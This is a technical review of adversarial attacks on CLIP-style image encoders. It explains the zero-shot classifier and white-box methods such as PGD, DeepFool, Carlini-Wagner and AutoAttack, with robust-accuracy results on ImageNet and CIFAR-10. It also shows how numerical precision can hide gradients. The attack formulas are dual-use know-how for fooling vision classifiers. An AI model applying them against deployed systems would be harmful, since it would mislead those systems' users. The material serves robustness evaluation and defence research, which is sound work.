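# Adversarial robustness of CLIP-style image encoders on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 under white-box and transfer attacks

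## How a CLIP encoder classifies images and what an attack on it is

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI released in 2021 and described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Alec Radford and colleagues, 2021). OpenAI trained the pair on 400 million images and their captions. CLIP can classify images without any labelled examples of the classes. A user writes down the class names, and CLIP picks the one that best fits the image. Many later models follow the same recipe, and their image networks are called CLIP-style encoders. Vision-language models such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use CLIP's image encoder to process their input images. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason to worry about attacks on the encoder.

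The attacks in this report use adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in 2013 for supervised classifiers, which are trained with class labels for the task at hand. CLIP's image encoder was instead trained with captions, and its classifier comes from a text encoder. Either difference could make CLIP easier or harder to fool, and separating their effects requires knowing what CLIP computes.

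### From captions to a classifier

The image encoder turns an image $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$, its embedding, and the text encoder turns a text $t$ into a vector $\psi(t)$ with the same number of entries. CLIP scales both to length 1, giving $u=\phi(x)/\|\phi(x)\|$ and $v=\psi(t)/\|\psi(t)\|$. The inner product $u\cdot v$ is the cosine of the angle between $u$ and $v$, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

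Training works on batches of $N$ image-caption pairs. CLIP computes all $N^2$ cosines and arranges them in a table with a row for each image and a column for each caption, so that the true pairs lie on the diagonal. The loss treats every row as a classification problem (which of these $N$ captions belongs to this image?) and every column likewise:

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_j e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_j}}+\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_j e^{s\,u_j\cdot v_i}}\right]$$

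Lowering the loss pulls matching images and captions together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. CLIP learns the scale factor $s$ along with its other parameters, and OpenAI capped it at 100. In *ATAC*, Su and Balogh (2025) divide by a temperature of 0.01, which is equivalent to multiplying by 100.

To classify, the user puts each of $K$ class names into a prompt template such as "a photo of a dog" and runs the $K$ sentences through the text encoder once. Call the normalised results $w_1,\dots,w_K$. The predicted class is

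$$\hat y(x)=\arg\max_{k}\; s\,(u\cdot w_k).$$

This is the zero-shot head. It repeats one row of the training table, with class prompts where the captions used to be.

The $w_k$ are constant once the user has chosen the prompts, and the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes them as static classification weights. Each score is a weighted sum of the entries of $u$, so the zero-shot head is a linear classifier on the normalised image embedding. The border between classes $a$ and $b$ is the flat surface through the origin where $u\cdot(w_a-w_b)=0$. All the non-linearity is in the mapping from pixels to $u$. An attacker who changes only pixels does not change the $w_k$ and has to turn $u across one of these borders. Changing the embedding's length has no effect on the scores because, as Schlarmann and colleagues point out, the cosine ignores length.

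A class with several prompts is still represented by one vector. For ImageNet, OpenAI used 80 templates to write prompts for each class, such as "a photo of a large dog" and "a photo of a little dog", and averaged their text embeddings.

The scale $s$ does not change which class wins, but it does change the probabilities. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.28 with "dog" and 0.25 with "cat". With $s=100$, the odds are $e^{3}$, or about 20 to 1 for "dog". Without the scale, they are $e^{0.03}$, or nearly even. Papers treat the scale differently, and *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) gives the formula without it. Most attacks follow the gradient of a loss built from these probabilities, so reproducing a published attack requires knowing whether its code uses the scale.

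### Three kinds of head

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled images, using features from the frozen image encoder. The last layer of a supervised network is also a linear classifier, but that whole network is trained on labelled images.

| Head | Score of class $k$ | Origin of the class vectors | Labels used for the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot head | $s\,(u\cdot w_k)$ | text embeddings of prompts | none |
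| Linear probe on CLIP | $a_k\cdot\phi(x)+b_k$ | fitted to labelled images | none |
| Last layer of a supervised network | $q_k\cdot h(x)+r_k$ | trained together with the network $h$ | all training labels |

Radford and colleagues describe the zero-shot head as a logistic regression with normalised inputs, normalised weights and no bias term. A probe's class vectors can have any length and each class has its own offset $b_k$, so training can adjust the class boundaries to fit the labelled images. In a supervised network, the labels also shape $h$, so its features are fitted to the specific classes on the list.

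Comparing zero-shot CLIP with a supervised network of the same architecture changes both the encoder and the head, so a difference in robustness could come from either. Replacing the zero-shot head with a probe on the same CLIP encoder changes only the head. Published comparisons do not all use the same pairing. On CIFAR-10, for example, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compares zero-shot CLIP with linear probes on standard networks. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) uses a small multilayer network as a nonlinear head on a frozen CLIP encoder.

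### What counts as an attack

Let $f_k(x)$ be the score of class $k$ and $y$ the true class. An adversarial example for $x$ is an image $z$ with

$$\arg\max_k f_k(z)\neq y,\qquad \|z-x\|_p\le\varepsilon,$$

where $z$ must also be a valid image, with no pixel value outside the permitted range. Some authors count any change of prediction instead, which lets in a move from one wrong class to another. For images that the model classified correctly to begin with, the two definitions agree as long as the change is too small to alter what the picture shows.

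The meaning of a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ depends on the norm used to measure the change. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change the red, green and blue values of every pixel by up to four steps each. The $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. For the same change to every value, the $L_2$ norm grows with image size, while the $L_\infty$ norm stays the same. Changing every value by 4/255 gives an $L_2$ norm of 0.87 on a 32 by 32 colour image and 6.1 on a 224 by 224 one.

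Such small changes suffice because the attacker chooses the sign of each one so that their effects on the loss add up across the tens of thousands of values in an image. Random noise of the same size does little because its effects mostly cancel. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) shows that, to first order, an $L_\infty$ attack raises the loss by roughly $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. For an $L_2$ attack, the multiplier is the gradient's Euclidean length.

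An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack must make it predict a class the attacker chose beforehand, and so needs a larger perturbation. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the increase was modest and that, in absolute terms, it shrank as image resolution rose.

Threat models also differ in what the attacker can access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's weights and uses them to compute gradients. For zero-shot CLIP, the attacker ordinarily has the prompts too. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on another model, called the surrogate, and applies it unchanged to the target. Wang and colleagues used a ResNet-152, a large convolutional network, as the surrogate in their transfer attack. With query access, the attacker submits images and estimates the gradient from changes in the output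 scores. White-box access gives the attacker the most information, so a model that withstands only the other two kinds of attack may do so because the attacker lacks information about it.

### Four measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack within a stated budget. The attack success rate counts only the images that the model got right before the attack, and gives the share of those that it gets wrong afterwards. If the attacker leaves the already misclassified images alone, the three obey

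$$\text{robust accuracy}=\text{clean accuracy}\times(1-\text{attack success rate}).$$

Su and Balogh, for instance, report that one of OpenAI's CLIP models has 85.12% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.43% robust accuracy at 4/255, so the attack's success rate is about 99.5%.

Robust accuracy and attack success rate can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose two classifiers are tested on the same 1,000 images. Model A classifies 900 correctly, and an attack flips 540 of those, a success rate of 60%. The remaining 360 correct answers give a robust accuracy of 36%. Model B classifies 600 correctly, and the attack flips 300 of those, which gives a success rate of 50% and a robust accuracy of 30%. The attack flips a smaller share of B's correct answers, but B has the lower robust accuracy because it had fewer correct answers to begin with. CLIP, like B, often has the lower clean accuracy on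 ImageNet. Wang and colleagues list 59.85% for zero-shot CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder and 76.13% for the supervised ResNet-50. A paper that reports only robust accuracy doesn't separate this difference in clean accuracy from the effect of the attack.

All these figures depend on how strong the attack was. An attack is an approximate search for an adversarial example within the budget, and it can fail even when one exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

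The remaining measure, the minimal perturbation, has no fixed budget. The attacker looks for the smallest change that alters each image's predicted class, and the evaluator reports a summary such as the median. This measure is useful when a fixed budget is too large to distinguish models. Under one white-box attack on ImageNet at 8/255, Wang and colleagues found 0% robust accuracy for both CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder and CLIP with the transformer ViT-B/16. The median minimal perturbations were 0.0002 and 0.0009, respectively, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, more than a fourfold difference. These values can rank the two models, but both are well under half of one step on the 0-to-255 scale, so saving the images in an ordinary file, which rounds pixel values to whole steps, would erase the perturbations.

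### ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Nearly all of this work uses the version of ImageNet with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation images. Many classes are similar, such as breeds of dog, so an untargeted attack often needs only a small change to the image. Most CLIP encoders take ImageNet images at 224 by 224 pixels. Attacks take a lot of compute, so researchers often run them on a sample. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 validation images, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points for an accuracy near 50%.

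CIFAR-10 has ten broad classes (airplane, cat, ship and so on) and 10,000 test images, drawn from the larger TinyImages collection. Attacking CIFAR-10 takes little enough compute that the same group used the whole test set. The images must be enlarged from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224 for CLIP, which raises the number of colour values per image from 3,072 to 150,528.

An attacker can add the perturbation before or after the image is enlarged. Perturbing the small image means choosing 3,072 values, each of which enlargement spreads over a patch of about seven by seven pixels, while perturbing the enlarged image means choosing all 150,528 values freely. Bilinear enlargement makes each new pixel a weighted average of old ones, so a small-image perturbation within an $L_\infty$ budget stays within it when enlarged. An attacker on the enlarged image can therefore do everything an attacker on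 the small image can, and much more. This holds only approximately for CLIP's own pipeline, which uses bicubic interpolation and can overshoot slightly. Enlargement also changes a perturbation's $L_2$ norm. For example, copying each pixel 49 times multiplies the norm by seven.

Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, measured how much it matters whether an image is perturbed before or after it is enlarged, though on a different task. A vision transformer had to tell CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images, and its score was the chance that it ranks a random pair correctly, with 50% for guessing. It scored 97.98% without an attack. A perturbation of 1/255 lowered the score to 93.11% when applied to the original 32 by 32 images, and to 41.33% when applied after they were enlarged to 384 by 384. Fort attacked only 32 images for this comparison,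 but a gap of more than fifty points is unlikely to be due to chance.

Less controlled experiments also suggest that classifiers are easier to fool on larger images. In *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), undefended CIFAR-100 classifiers withstood every attack best at the original image size. Underfitting may explain part of this result, because the classifiers for larger images used weights from training at 32 by 32 pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the mean squared change needed to fool the frozen CLIP encoder with a trained head on 90% of images from thirty food classes. It fell from $4.0\times10^{-6}$ at 64 by 64 pixels to $6.1\times10^{-7}$ at 400 by 400, even though the encoder always received 224 by 224 inputs.

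Papers differ in the image size at which they attack CIFAR-10. Xing and colleagues, like Su and Balogh, put every dataset through CLIP's own preprocessing, so their budgets most likely apply to the enlarged image. Supervised CIFAR-10 models often take the small image directly. In the experiments of *The Scissors Effect* (2026), models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, receive 32 by 32 inputs, while other architectures receive images enlarged to 224 by 224. A budget of 4/255 allows a much stronger attack on the enlarged images. Comparing CLIP's robust accuracy from one paper with a supervised model's from another can therefore make CLIP look less robust than it is, because the attack on CLIP had more pixels to change.

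## White-box attacks through the text-prompted classifier

An attacker who has CLIP's weights and the user's prompts can attack the zero-shot head in the same way as a supervised classifier. The attack needs only a score for each class and the gradients of those scores with respect to the pixels. Since the class vectors computed from the prompts are fixed, each step computes gradients through the image encoder alone. Stanislav Fort demonstrated such an attack in January 2021, the month OpenAI released CLIP.

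### From the loss back to the pixels

Most attacks try to raise the cross-entropy loss of the true class, $\ell(x)=-\log p_y(x)$. Here $p_k(x)$ is the probability of class $k$, which the softmax function computes from the scores $s\,(u\cdot w_k)$. By the chain rule, the gradient of this loss with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla_x \ell = J(x)^{\top}\,\frac{I-uu^{\top}}{\|\phi(x)\|}\; s\sum_{k\neq y}p_k\,(w_k-w_y).$$

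The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The sum is a direction in embedding space that points away from the true class's text vector and towards those of the other classes, with more probable classes weighted more heavily. The fraction removes the part of that direction that would only change the embedding's length, which doesn't affect the scores. $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of every embedding entry with respect to every pixel value, and its transpose maps the direction back to the pixels. Standard software computes the product in one backward pass through the image encoder.

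The perturbation budget applies to pixel values before CLIP's preprocessing, which subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation of about 0.27. An attack that mistakenly applies a budget of 4/255 to the normalised values changes the original pixels by at most about 1.1/255, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

### One step, then many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

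$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x)).$$

If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, shifting each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign would raise it as much as any change within the $L_\infty$ budget could. But the encoder is not linear, so the gradient at $x$ may poorly predict the loss at a distance of $\varepsilon$.

The basic iterative method (BIM) takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

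$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x_t))\big),\qquad x_0=x.$$

The projection $\Pi$ clips each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and to the permitted range. BIM can therefore follow a curved path to a point that a single step would miss.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues made standard in 2017, uses the same update but starts from a random point within the budget. The attacker can repeat it from several starting points and keep the best result. PGD also works with other norms. For an $L_2$ budget, the step follows the gradient divided by its Euclidean length, and the projection shrinks any perturbation that exceeds the budget.

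Papers on CLIP use the name PGD loosely. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2024) describes a version of PGD that is actually BIM, because it starts from the original image. The attack runs for 100 steps with both the step size and the budget set to 1/255, so each pixel value can only keep its original value or differ from it by exactly 1/255. The attack can keep jumping back and forth across a good solution, and more steps do not make the jumps smaller.

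The momentum iterative method (MIM) adds a memory of earlier gradients:

$$g_{t+1}=\mu g_t+\frac{\nabla_x\ell(x_t)}{\|\nabla_x\ell(x_t)\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big).$$

With $\mu=0$, this is BIM. With $\mu=1$, a common choice, all past gradients count equally, so a direction that recurs across steps contributes more than one that appears in a single step. Dividing each gradient by its $L_1$ norm stops a few large gradients from dominating the sum. MIM is mainly used in transfer attacks, because recurring directions tend to depend less on the details of one model.

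### A worked example with the margin

All these attacks use a fixed budget and try to raise the loss as far as they can. Another approach is to ask how far the image is from a class border. In terms of cosines, the margin is

$$m(x)=u\cdot w_y-\max_{k\neq y}u\cdot w_k,$$

and the prediction is wrong once $m$ falls below zero.

In an invented example with only two classes, an image of a dog has a cosine similarity of 0.28 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.24 with "a photo of a cat". At a scale of 100 the scores are 28 and 24, so the probability of "dog" is $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or about 98%, even though the cosines differ by only 0.04.

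Suppose also that the gradient of the margin with respect to the pixels has an $L_1$ norm of 40, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. An attacker who changes every value by $\delta$, each in the worst direction, lowers the margin by about $40\delta$. The change needed to reach the border is therefore

$$\delta\approx\frac{0.04}{40}=0.001,$$

which is about a quarter of 1/255. It is also close to the median minimal perturbation of 0.0009 that Wang and colleagues measured for CLIP's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet.

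A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the average gradient entry in this example is 0.00027, and no single pixel has much effect on the margin. If the entries are all of similar size, random changes of 1/255 in each value would typically shift the margin by about 0.0004, a hundredth of the shift needed.

An attacker who has to save the result in an ordinary image file can't change a value by a quarter of a step, but can change some values by a full step. By the same linear estimate, changing about a quarter of the values, those with the largest gradients, is enough.

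The 98% confidence does not measure how easily the model can be fooled. Without the scale factor, the model would give the same image a 51% probability of being a "dog", and the same perturbation would still fool it, because the scale multiplies both the margin and its gradient and so cancels out of their ratio.

### DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner

DeepFool, which Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2016, repeats this linear estimate until the prediction changes. For each rival class $k$, let $m_k=u\cdot w_y-u\cdot w_k$ be the true class's lead and $g_k=\nabla_x m_k$ its gradient. DeepFool picks the rival whose border appears nearest and steps straight to it. In the $L_\infty$ version,

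$$k^*=\arg\min_{k\neq y}\frac{|m_k|}{\|g_k\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=x_t-\frac{|m_{k^*}|}{\|g_{k^*}\|_1}\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{k^*}).$$

DeepFool has no perturbation budget and instead estimates the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The original $L_2$ version divides each score gap by the Euclidean length of its gradient and moves the image along the gradient itself. A small overshoot at the end carries the image across the decision boundary. DeepFool doesn't always choose the highest-scoring wrong class, because a slightly lower-scoring one may have a steeper gradient. Computing a gradient for each of ImageNet's 999 wrong classes would be slow, so implementations usually consider only the ten or so highest-scoring classes.

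The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W, 2017) also looks for a small perturbation, but does so by optimisation. It minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\,\max\big(m(x+\delta),\,-\kappa\big).$$

The first term keeps the perturbation small, and the second pushes the margin down until the wrong class leads by $\kappa$. After that the second term is constant, and the optimiser only shrinks $\delta$. An outer search finds a suitable constant $c$. C&W takes many more steps than DeepFool but can recover from a bad early choice of direction.

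Both constants depend on whether the code includes CLIP's scale. Setting $\kappa=1$ requires a lead of 0.01 in cosine similarity with the scale and 1.0 without it. A lead of 1.0 is practically unattainable because the text embeddings of class prompts lie close together. The attack may fail for this reason alone if the attacker copies settings from a supervised classifier and uses unscaled cosines.

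Papers on CLIP often use "C&W" to mean a simpler attack than the original, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. For instance, Xing and colleagues report a 10-step C&W attack with a fixed $L_\infty$ budget of 1/255, which is most likely PGD with C&W's margin loss in place of cross-entropy.

### AutoAttack

PGD's result depends on the step size, the number of steps and the loss, and an evaluator who picks these badly will overestimate robustness. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 to remove most of these choices. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail.

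Two of the four use Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that sets its own step size $\eta_t$. Each update takes an ordinary PGD step to a trial point and then mixes in some of the previous movement:

$$\tilde x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+\eta_t\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\ell(x_t))\big),$$

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+0.75\,(\tilde x_{t+1}-x_t)+0.25\,(x_t-x_{t-1})\big).$$

APGD starts with a step size of $2\varepsilon$ and checks at set checkpoints whether the loss is still rising. If progress has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. This avoids the oscillation that a large fixed step can cause.

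AutoAttack runs APGD once with cross-entropy and then with a targeted form of the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. In its simpler, untargeted form, the DLR loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x)=-\frac{f_y(x)-\max_{k\neq y}f_k(x)}{f_{(1)}(x)-f_{(3)}(x)},$$

where $f_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th highest score. The numerator is the margin. The denominator cancels any factor common to all the scores, including CLIP's scale of 100. The targeted form replaces the strongest rival with a chosen class, and AutoAttack tries nine of them. On CIFAR-10 that covers every wrong class, and on ImageNet it covers the nine that score highest.

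The remaining two attacks are FAB and Square Attack. FAB refines DeepFool by repeatedly pulling the perturbed image back towards the original. Square Attack changes random square patches and keeps the changes that bring the image closer to being misclassified. It uses no gradients, so it can reveal weaknesses in a model whose gradients are misleading.

The full set of attacks takes a lot of compute, and many evaluations use only part of it. Schlarmann and colleagues ran the two APGD attacks for 100 iterations each. They chose the targeted DLR loss because the untargeted one, which earlier work on CLIP had used, is weaker.

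### How the scale and low precision can hide the gradient

CLIP's scale factor $s$ can make the gradient very small in attacks that use cross-entropy. With two classes, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the margin multiplied by $-s(1-p_y)$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. As the margin grows, $1-p_y$ approaches zero, and it shrinks very fast when $s$ is 100.

| Margin in cosine | $1-p_y$ at scale 100 | Size of multiplier at scale 100 | Size of multiplier without the scale |
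|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.018 | 1.8 | 0.49 |
| 0.10 | 0.000045 | 0.0045 | 0.48 |
| 0.15 | 0.00000031 | 0.000031 | 0.46 |
| 0.20 | 0.0000000021 | 0.00000021 | 0.45 |

In exact arithmetic this would not affect FGSM or PGD, which use only the sign of each gradient entry, but computers round very small numbers to zero. OpenAI's published code runs CLIP in half precision by default on a GPU, and the smallest positive value in this 16-bit format is about $6\times10^{-8}$.

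An attack can reach that limit quickly. In the worked example, the average entry of the margin's gradient was 0.00027. If the margin were 0.10 instead of 0.04, the corresponding entry of the cross-entropy gradient would be about $1.2\times10^{-6}$. Code that averages the loss over a batch of 256 images divides this by 256, giving $4.7\times10^{-9}$, which half precision rounds to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD leaves the pixel unchanged. If this happens to most pixels, the evaluation records a fragile image as robust. This is a case of gradient masking, in which misleading gradients make a model look more robust than it is.

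Rounding can also make $p_y$ exactly 1. In half precision, this happens once the true class leads by about 8.3 in score, or 0.083 in cosine. In single precision (32-bit), it happens at a cosine lead of about 0.173. Code that computes $p_y-1$ from the rounded probability then gets zero, so the attack no longer pushes the image away from its true class. Library functions that compute the logarithm and softmax together are less prone to this.

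Margin losses largely avoid the problem because their gradient doesn't shrink as confidence grows. At a margin of 0.10, the average gradient entry in the example is still 0.00027, or 0.027 with the scale, and both values remain nonzero after division by 256. The DLR loss has the same advantage.

Removing the scale from cross-entropy keeps the gradient large but makes its direction worse. Suppose "truck" is a third class, with a cosine of 0.15. At a scale of 100, "cat" gets about 8,100 times as much weight as "truck" in the gradient, so the attack concentrates on the nearest border. Without the scale, "cat" gets only 1.09 times as much. On ImageNet, an unscaled attack would mostly move the image towards the average of the 999 wrong classes.

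Even with a margin loss, half precision is too coarse for very small perturbations. Wang and colleagues found a median minimal perturbation of 0.0002 for CLIP's ResNet-50, but half-precision numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart. If a bright pixel changes by 0.0002, rounding either erases the change or more than doubles it. Attacks that search for minimal perturbations of this size therefore need single precision throughout.

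Attacks on LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, a related task, provide direct evidence that numerical precision matters. Schlarmann and colleagues first ran APGD in half precision, then attacked the images that had withstood the attack again in single precision, which they describe as stronger but requiring more compute. They did not measure the effect of precision on the zero-shot head, where the extra factor of 100 could make it larger.

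### How much accuracy survives

White-box attacks remove almost all of undefended CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy before and after the attacks. Three of its sources are described above, and the fourth is *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Among the ViT encoders, ViT-B/32 cuts the image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, ViT-B/16 uses smaller patches, and ViT-L/14 is a larger network with even smaller patches.

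| Budget | Encoder | Attack | ImageNet (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | ViT-B/32 | PGD, 100 steps | 59.15 → 1.24 | 88.06 → 2.42 | Yu and colleagues |
| 1/255 | ViT-B/32 | C&W, steps not given | 59.15 → 1.14 | 88.06 → 0.36 | Yu and colleagues |
| 1/255 | ViT-B/32 | AutoAttack, standard version | 59.15 → 0.04 | 88.06 → 0.01 | Yu and colleagues |
| 1/255 | CLIP, size not given | PGD, 10 steps | 59.69 → 1.15 | 85.12 → 0.74 | Xing and colleagues |
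| 1/255 | CLIP, size not given | C&W, 10 steps | 59.69 → 1.46 | 85.12 → 0.87 | Xing and colleagues |
| 1/255 | ViT-B/16 | PGD, 10 steps | 63.9 → 0.0 | 88.1 → 0.5 | Nie and colleagues |
| 2/255 | ViT-L/14 | APGD with two losses, 100 steps each | 74.9 → 0.0 | 95.2 → 0.0 | Schlarmann and colleagues |
| 4/255 | ViT-L/14 | APGD with two losses, 100 steps each | 74.9 → 0.0 | 95.2 → 0.0 | Schlarmann and colleagues |
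| 4/255 | CLIP, size not given | PGD, 10 steps | 59.69 → 0.00 | 85.12 → 0.43 | Xing and colleagues |
| 4/255 | ViT-B/16 | AutoAttack, 50 steps | 63.9 → 0.0 | no separate figure | Nie and colleagues |

At 4/255, Nie and colleagues report CIFAR-10 only as part of an average over six general datasets. Average accuracy was 0.0% under both 50-step PGD and AutoAttack. Because that figure is rounded, accuracy on CIFAR-10 alone could be at most 0.3%. They also found 0.0% accuracy on ImageNet when the attack had to make the model assign each image to a particular wrong class.

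A budget of 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store, is enough to fool CLIP on nearly every image. Nie and colleagues found that ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 both averaged 4.0% robust accuracy across the six general datasets under 10-step PGD at this budget, even though the larger ViT-L/14 has much higher clean accuracy.

### What the leftover percentages mean

The small differences in the table probably reflect the attacks more than the models. When Yu and colleagues attacked the same ViT-B/32 at the same budget, 100-step PGD reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 2.42% and AutoAttack reduced it to 0.01%. Nearly all the images that survived PGD were therefore still vulnerable to a stronger attack. The gap was much wider on STL-10, which also has ten broad classes. Accuracy there was 26.11% under PGD, 10.59% under C&W and 0.03% under AutoAttack.

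Vanishing cross-entropy gradients would produce this pattern. CLIP classifies 97% of STL-10 images correctly, probably with large margins on many of them, and an attack with a margin loss succeeded on more than half of the images that had survived the cross-entropy attack. But Xing and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation. Their C&W attack was slightly weaker than their PGD attack on all three datasets, leaving 12.23% accuracy on STL-10 against 11.0%. Their 10-step PGD also left far fewer STL-10 images correctly classified than Yu and colleagues' 100-step version, on a model with similar clean accuracy. The large fixed step could equally plausibly explain why the 100-step attack was weak. Yu and colleagues don't give a cause. Running their attack with a smaller step, and then in higher precision, would separate the two explanations.

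Another of their results suggests that the attack was weak. Under PGD, CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 2.42% at a budget of 1/255 and averaged 2.15% over budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. Every perturbation allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 4/255, so a good attack should reduce accuracy clearly further at the larger budget unless the model already misclassifies every image. Yu and colleagues describe these attacks as two-step, but *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (Naghavian and Tavassolipour, 2025) reprints the same averages and labels them as 100-step PGD.

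Their other figures for undefended CLIP also come from Yu and colleagues, so they aren't separate measurements. Su and Balogh's CIFAR-10 result at 4/255 probably isn't one either, because it matches Xing and colleagues' result to two decimal places for both clean and robust accuracy.

AutoAttack results aren't always comparable across papers. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-Language Models*, by Dong, Zhang and colleagues, also reports AutoAttack results for ViT-B/32, with robust accuracy of 0.00% on ImageNet, 4.09% on CIFAR-10 and 16.23% on STL-10. The results table doesn't state the budget, although Dong, Zhang and colleagues trained their defended models at 1/255. If the budget and preprocessing were the same as in Yu and colleagues' test, the lower figures are the better estimates, because measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

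### Newer encoders

All of these measurements, including those in the papers from 2025 and 2026, are of OpenAI's 2021 CLIP models or models with very similar clean accuracy. White-box results at the same budgets are scarce for Google's SigLIP 2 and for Meta's MetaCLIP and Perception Encoder. The attacks would need little adjustment to work on these models. SigLIP 2, for example, trains with a separate yes-or-no loss for each image-text pair, but its zero-shot classifier still picks the prompt with the highest cosine similarity to the image.

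*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares newer encoders, including two versions of MetaCLIP, Apple's DFN and EVA02. Its attacks include covering parts of the image and overlaying masks of varying opacity, which are much more visible than a change of 1/255. EVA02 was the most consistent of the four. DFN, whose training data had been filtered for quality, did worse than the MetaCLIP version trained on less data under heavy occlusion. These rankings provide little evidence about robustness to small pixel changes. Until someone runs a strong white-box attack on these encoders, the safest assumption is that they are as fragile as the older ones.

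### What the attack changes in the image

The perturbations that fool CLIP consist mostly of fine detail. Nie and colleagues blurred 1,000 ImageNet images by increasing amounts and measured how much each embedding changed. The embeddings of clean images and of images with random noise changed gradually, while those of attacked images changed sharply as soon as the blur removed the finer detail, even at a budget of 1/255.

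Nie and colleagues found that the loss gradient is large for medium and fine detail, so a small change at those scales has a large effect. This explains why attacks end up there. When they restricted an attack to coarse patterns, it needed a budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as a fine-detail attack at 2/255, and it left visible waves in the image.

Yu and colleagues located the part of each image that most strongly matched the true class's prompt. In their examples, this was often the animal's head before the attack and the background or another object afterwards. The examples are a handful of selected images, so we can't tell from them how common this shift is.

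Attacked images can also look unusually stable. When Xing and colleagues added random noise of 1/255 or 4/255 to clean and attacked images, the embeddings of the attacked images moved less. They moved more than those of the clean images only under stronger noise. The researchers argue that PGD has already pushed the image along the directions to which the encoder is most sensitive, into a region where small random changes have little effect. They support this with a first-order approximation, but the argument is more intuitive than rigorous.

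PGD's images may be stable partly because PGD keeps changing them after they cross the decision border. In the worked example, a change of 0.001 reaches the border, but PGD has a budget of 1/255, or about 0.004. By the linear estimate, it would end with "cat" ahead by 0.117 in cosine similarity, or odds of more than 100,000 to 1. DeepFool stops just past the border, so its images would probably be less stable, and a small amount of noise could restore the original prediction.

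## Attacks on the image embedding that need no labels or prompts

An attack on the zero-shot head's loss requires the prompts and the true class of each image. An embedding attack requires only the image and the encoder. The attacker looks for a small perturbation that turns the embedding away from its starting point:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{\phi(x+\delta)\cdot\phi(x)}{\|\phi(x+\delta)\|\,\|\phi(x)\|}.$$

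PGD can minimise this cosine without information about the classifier that later uses the embedding. This matters because many applications share a few public encoders. Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, note that a few zero-shot classifiers on the model-sharing site Hugging Face had far more downloads than the rest, so an attacker could often guess which encoder a target uses.

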